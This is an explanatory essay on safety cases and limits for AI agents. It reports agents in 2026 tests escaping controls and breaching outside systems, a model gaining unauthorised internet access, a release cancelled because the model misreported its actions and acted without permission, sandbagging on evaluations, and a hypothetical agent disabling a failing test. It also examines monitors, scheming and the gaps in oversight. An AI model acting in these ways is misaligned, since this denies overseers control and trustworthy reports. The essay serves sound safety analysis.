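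Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’* (2026) dismisses guardrails as naive, arguing that a program built to get round obstacles will treat them as obstacles too. It predicts that developers will usually have to remove abilities such as logging in with passwords or making payments. The criticism is persuasive against instructions and against barriers with gaps in them. But taking away a password also limits what the agent can reach, so the proposed remedy is a stricter form of bounding behaviour, and it would make the agent much less useful.

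Limits on what an agent can reach work less well once software controls something physical. *Open questions in physical AI safety* points out that sandboxes (isolated computing environments), trial runs and rollbacks work reliably for software but only approximately for robots. The developer can restore a deleted database from a backup but cannot undo a landing on a child. The fleet agent's permissions therefore have to stop it before a change is released, for instance by letting it propose changes to the landing rule but never install them.

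### How imposed limits held up in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI systems in its cybersecurity tests had evaded technical controls and compromised systems they were not supposed to reach, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* reports that OpenAI later called this a "warning shot". OpenAI had imposed technical barriers as well as instructions, and the barriers failed. A claim that an agent cannot escape therefore needs its own evidence, including tests in which capable agents try to escape.

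Anthropic disclosed at the end of the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so they were not isolated as planned. A safety case that cited the plan would have been wrong from the start, and examining the models' reasoning would not have revealed the error.

On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training got limited internet access through a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

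GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because the limit depended on the model's own restraint. OpenAI cancelled its release because it was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra was, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Internal tests found the problem before the public got the model. But they also showed that a newer model can stay within its authorised scope less reliably than its predecessor, so developers have to test this restraint again in every version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*.

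People disagree about what the July incident shows about AI in general. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in lectures published as Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not escalate to treating humans as obstacles or aiming for complete control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose writers disclaim any special knowledge of AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that they broke instructions and hacked outside databases. The official can leave the question of volition open, because an agent has still crossed a boundary even if it did so because training rewarded high scores.

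#### Stopping an agent in time

OpenAI has since built a stronger kind of limit. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system the company announced in November for its research computers. Each job gets an identity number, and whenever it requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. A job that is ordered to stop loses access to model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails. The check is separate from the jobs' own code, which researchers change often.

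The 35-second wait for Control Room begins when a person or a system decides to intervene. In June, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported that OpenAI reviewed about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, roughly 30 minutes after each session. An agent that took one action a second could take 1,800 actions in that time, compared with 35 during the wait for Control Room. OpenAI has since given live monitoring a larger role, which matters more here than eliminating the 35-second wait.

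Somebody also needs the authority to give the order. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the analysis that Help Net Security covered, applied methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a typical AI company, which it reconstructed from public documents. It found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was finished, but none that could withdraw that approval. A company may well have given someone that role privately, but an outside official could not assume so.

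### Arguing that the agent lacks the ability

The quality of the agent's restrictions would matter less if the agent could not cause a catastrophe even without them. Clymer and colleagues use the term "inability argument" for the case that a system is this limited. They compare it to arguing that a robber will not steal a diamond because he is an infant. An inability argument has six premises, each of which can fail in a different way.

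1. A red team has identified the strategies by which users or the AI system could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted it. For the fleet agent, one might be to insert a hidden fault into every drone.
2. The red team has designed safe substitutes, called proxy tasks, such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. Hiding a fault in a practice program might be one. A system could fail such a task and still succeed at the real thing by another route.
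3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers have trained it on demonstrations of how to do them. Without this step, a poor score might only reflect a poor prompt.
4. Such training reliably brings out the abilities a system has. Clymer and colleagues consider this poorly understood. The training data may be too narrow, or an advanced system might resist the training to hide what it can do.
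5. The system will stay incapable throughout the period of use, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the system itself. Somebody may later write supporting software that makes the same model much more capable, and the red team cannot test software that does not exist.

If the official is 98 per cent sure of each of the six premises, her doubts can add up to as much as 12 per cent, which leaves her at least 88 per cent sure that all six are true. If any premise is false, the argument no longer rules out a catastrophe, though one may not happen. Clymer and colleagues suggest 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe during a period of use.

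Developers can add a margin of safety by testing easier versions of each task. For example, a model that cannot find a fault that a colleague has pointed out is far from being able to hide one in a fleet. Clymer and colleagues think this reasoning shows that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is safe. They rate inability arguments as potentially strong, but weak for more capable systems, because an AI that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. If a developer sells the fleet agent on its skill at finding and fixing faults, it will soon be hard to argue that the agent could not plant one.

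### The review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It concerned scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Its structure is short:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is in.
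- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues tested the premises in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, but could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a decision or written it as research.

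The reviewers first objected to the scope of the case. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. It also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

They then looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' threshold. Both cases were also accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was arguing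 about deliberate harm, and a scheming model might still need some stealth to get a harmful change past a reviewer. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one accepted change can cause severe harm, so the model might need to deceive people only once.

Barrett and colleagues found that the tests behind the second premise gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do the tasks tested, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. The tests also did not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

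Sandbagging is especially damaging because it can undermine the evidence for both halves of the premise at once. Suppose the official is 80 per cent sure that the model lacks stealth and 80 per cent sure that it lacks awareness. If her two doubts were independent, the chance that it has both would be only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But a model that recognised the tests and held back would do badly on both sets of tests, so the chance could be as high as 20 per cent.

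#### The comparison with employees

Google DeepMind based its claim that an AI would need exceptional stealth on experience with people. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no worked examples or case studies supporting this premise and considered it an intuitive analogy.

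They also listed ways the analogy fails. AI systems act faster and on a larger scale than employees, and produce more than people can read. If the fleet agent proposes 2,000 changes a day and a reviewer can properly examine 20, the other 99 per cent go through without proper review. The systems' failures are also more correlated, as with the thousand identical drones. Overseers suffer from automation bias, tiredness and too many alerts, and the model's output may manipulate them. A company's long experience with dishonest employees is therefore weak evidence of how well the same checks would work on agents.

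The reviewers' broadest objection is that any case built only on tests of a model lacks the evidence about the organisation that aviation and nuclear power also require, including how it develops, changes and supervises its systems. They also noted that developers are working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on, so the case should state which observations would invalidate it. They regard most of these gaps as typical of the field rather than specific to Google DeepMind.

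#### When inability runs out

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability arguments to control arguments, and then to arguments that a capable system is trustworthy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what the last kind would need. Developers would train a model by having it argue in debates, on the theory that honesty is the winning strategy. They would have to support four claims: the model has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The sketch also lists unsolved research problems. The fourth claim would be easier to support for an agent that drafts replies to customers than for one that reschedules drone landings.

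Clean behaviour alone may not strengthen an argument that an agent is safe. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* notes that it is much easier to be 80 per cent confident that scheming isn't a problem than to be nearly certain of it in 80 per cent of possible cases. Even a thousand clean tests would not provide that near certainty if a scheming agent would pass them too.

### Proving safety from a model of the world

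David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. For the fleet agent, the verifier might prove that new landing code keeps the chance of hitting a person below one in a billion, given the world model's description of gardens, drones and people.

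The main criticism concerns that last condition. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that nobody can model or measure the world in enough detail to close the gap. If the proof bounds the probability of harm at ε in the model, and the model's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most d, the true probability of harm is at most ε + d. With ε at one in a billion and d at one in 1,000, almost all of that bound comes from possible errors in the model, so a stricter proof would barely lower it.

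Defenders of the proposal, including its co-author Nora Ammann, reply that they seek guarantees relative to a stated model and never promised certainty about the world. People could examine the model's assumptions, and the model could represent its own uncertainty. The defenders would also start with limited domains. This defence is reasonable for a power grid or a chemical plant, which engineers already model well. It is much weaker for an agent with access to the whole internet, whose surroundings include other people's software and anything strangers choose to write.

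Yoshua Bengio, another co-author, and his colleagues have since worked out how a system might allow for not knowing which theory of the world is true. The system gives each theory on a list a prior probability and updates these probabilities as it collects data. If the true theory has a prior of 1 per cent, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that its probability will never fall below one in 10,000, which is 1 per cent of the prior, however long the system runs. A cautious system can therefore block any action that looks too dangerous under any theory whose probability is at least one in 10,000, and this check will include the true theory as long as its probability stays that high.

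This bound does not depend on the agent's intentions, but it requires the true theory to be on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* identifies this assumption as the limit of the guarantee. If no theory on the list allows for a person under a wet towel, the calculation does not protect her. A long list also makes the system very cautious, since one theory that overstates the danger is enough to block an action.

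*Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* also questions whether anyone can give strong assurances soon enough about a system that was not designed for formal verification. If an agent writes code, its developer can partly avoid this problem by verifying the code instead of the agent. The fleet agent could submit each new landing rule with a proof that the rule never permits a descent when the camera software reports a person within five metres. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and the check would not depend on how the agent found the rule or what it intended. As with the readable landing rule, the proof would not cover people the camera software misses.

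### What explanation adds

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which their most advanced models learn from rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level. The proposal would move assurance earlier than usual, since agents can do damage while developers are still training and testing them.

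Most of the guidelines concern limits on behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists stronger isolation, attempts by models to break it, and a live monitor that alerts a person on call and pauses the run before harm occurs. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the model's later use. Mowshowitz is unsure they would be enough, but thinks full adoption would put developers far ahead of current practice.

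Explanations have a supporting role. OpenAI wants a model's written reasoning hidden from the automated graders that reward the model, to help keep that reasoning monitorable. It also wants developers to keep unalterable transcripts of what agents do and to investigate cases of misalignment. If a transcript records that the fleet agent switched off a failing test to get a release out, an engineer can check the test, find out which reward encouraged this, and look for other releases with the same fault.

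An agent's explanation can also weaken the checks on its work. Help Net Security describes how coding agents send reviewers their own account of what they did and why, along with the code. Reviewers who read this account tend to accept the stated intention, so they judge the code less independently. A reviewer could read the code before the explanation, since people made somewhat better use of advice when they had to think before seeing it. The agent's code and tests also accumulate in the company's files, where reviewers come to treat them as normal, so the tests can miss the same problems that the agent consistently misses in its code.

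By November OpenAI had begun requiring safety cases for running agents on its research computers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI therefore combines isolation with monitoring, which depends partly on whether a model's written reasoning reveals unsafe plans. Explanation thus helps support the claim that the limits are holding, but this support is weakening as newer models become harder to monitor.

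Outsiders have begun to examine these claims. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks and reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of lost control. One assessor, Apollo Research, will test four claims quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Another, Goodfire, will study the models' internals. The fourth claim matters most to the official, because if subversive reasoning could escape detection, the lack of recorded attempts would be much weaker evidence that there had been none. Mowshowitz objects that the assessors do not have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,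 Sam Altman, had promised.

On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Developers would therefore need some insight into a model's behaviour before building a more capable one, even if the existing model had stayed within its operating limits so far.

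OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower values. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that the proposal leaves enforcement open and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. A regulator who adopted the measure today would have to rely on OpenAI's own figures to judge how close its models were to the threshold.
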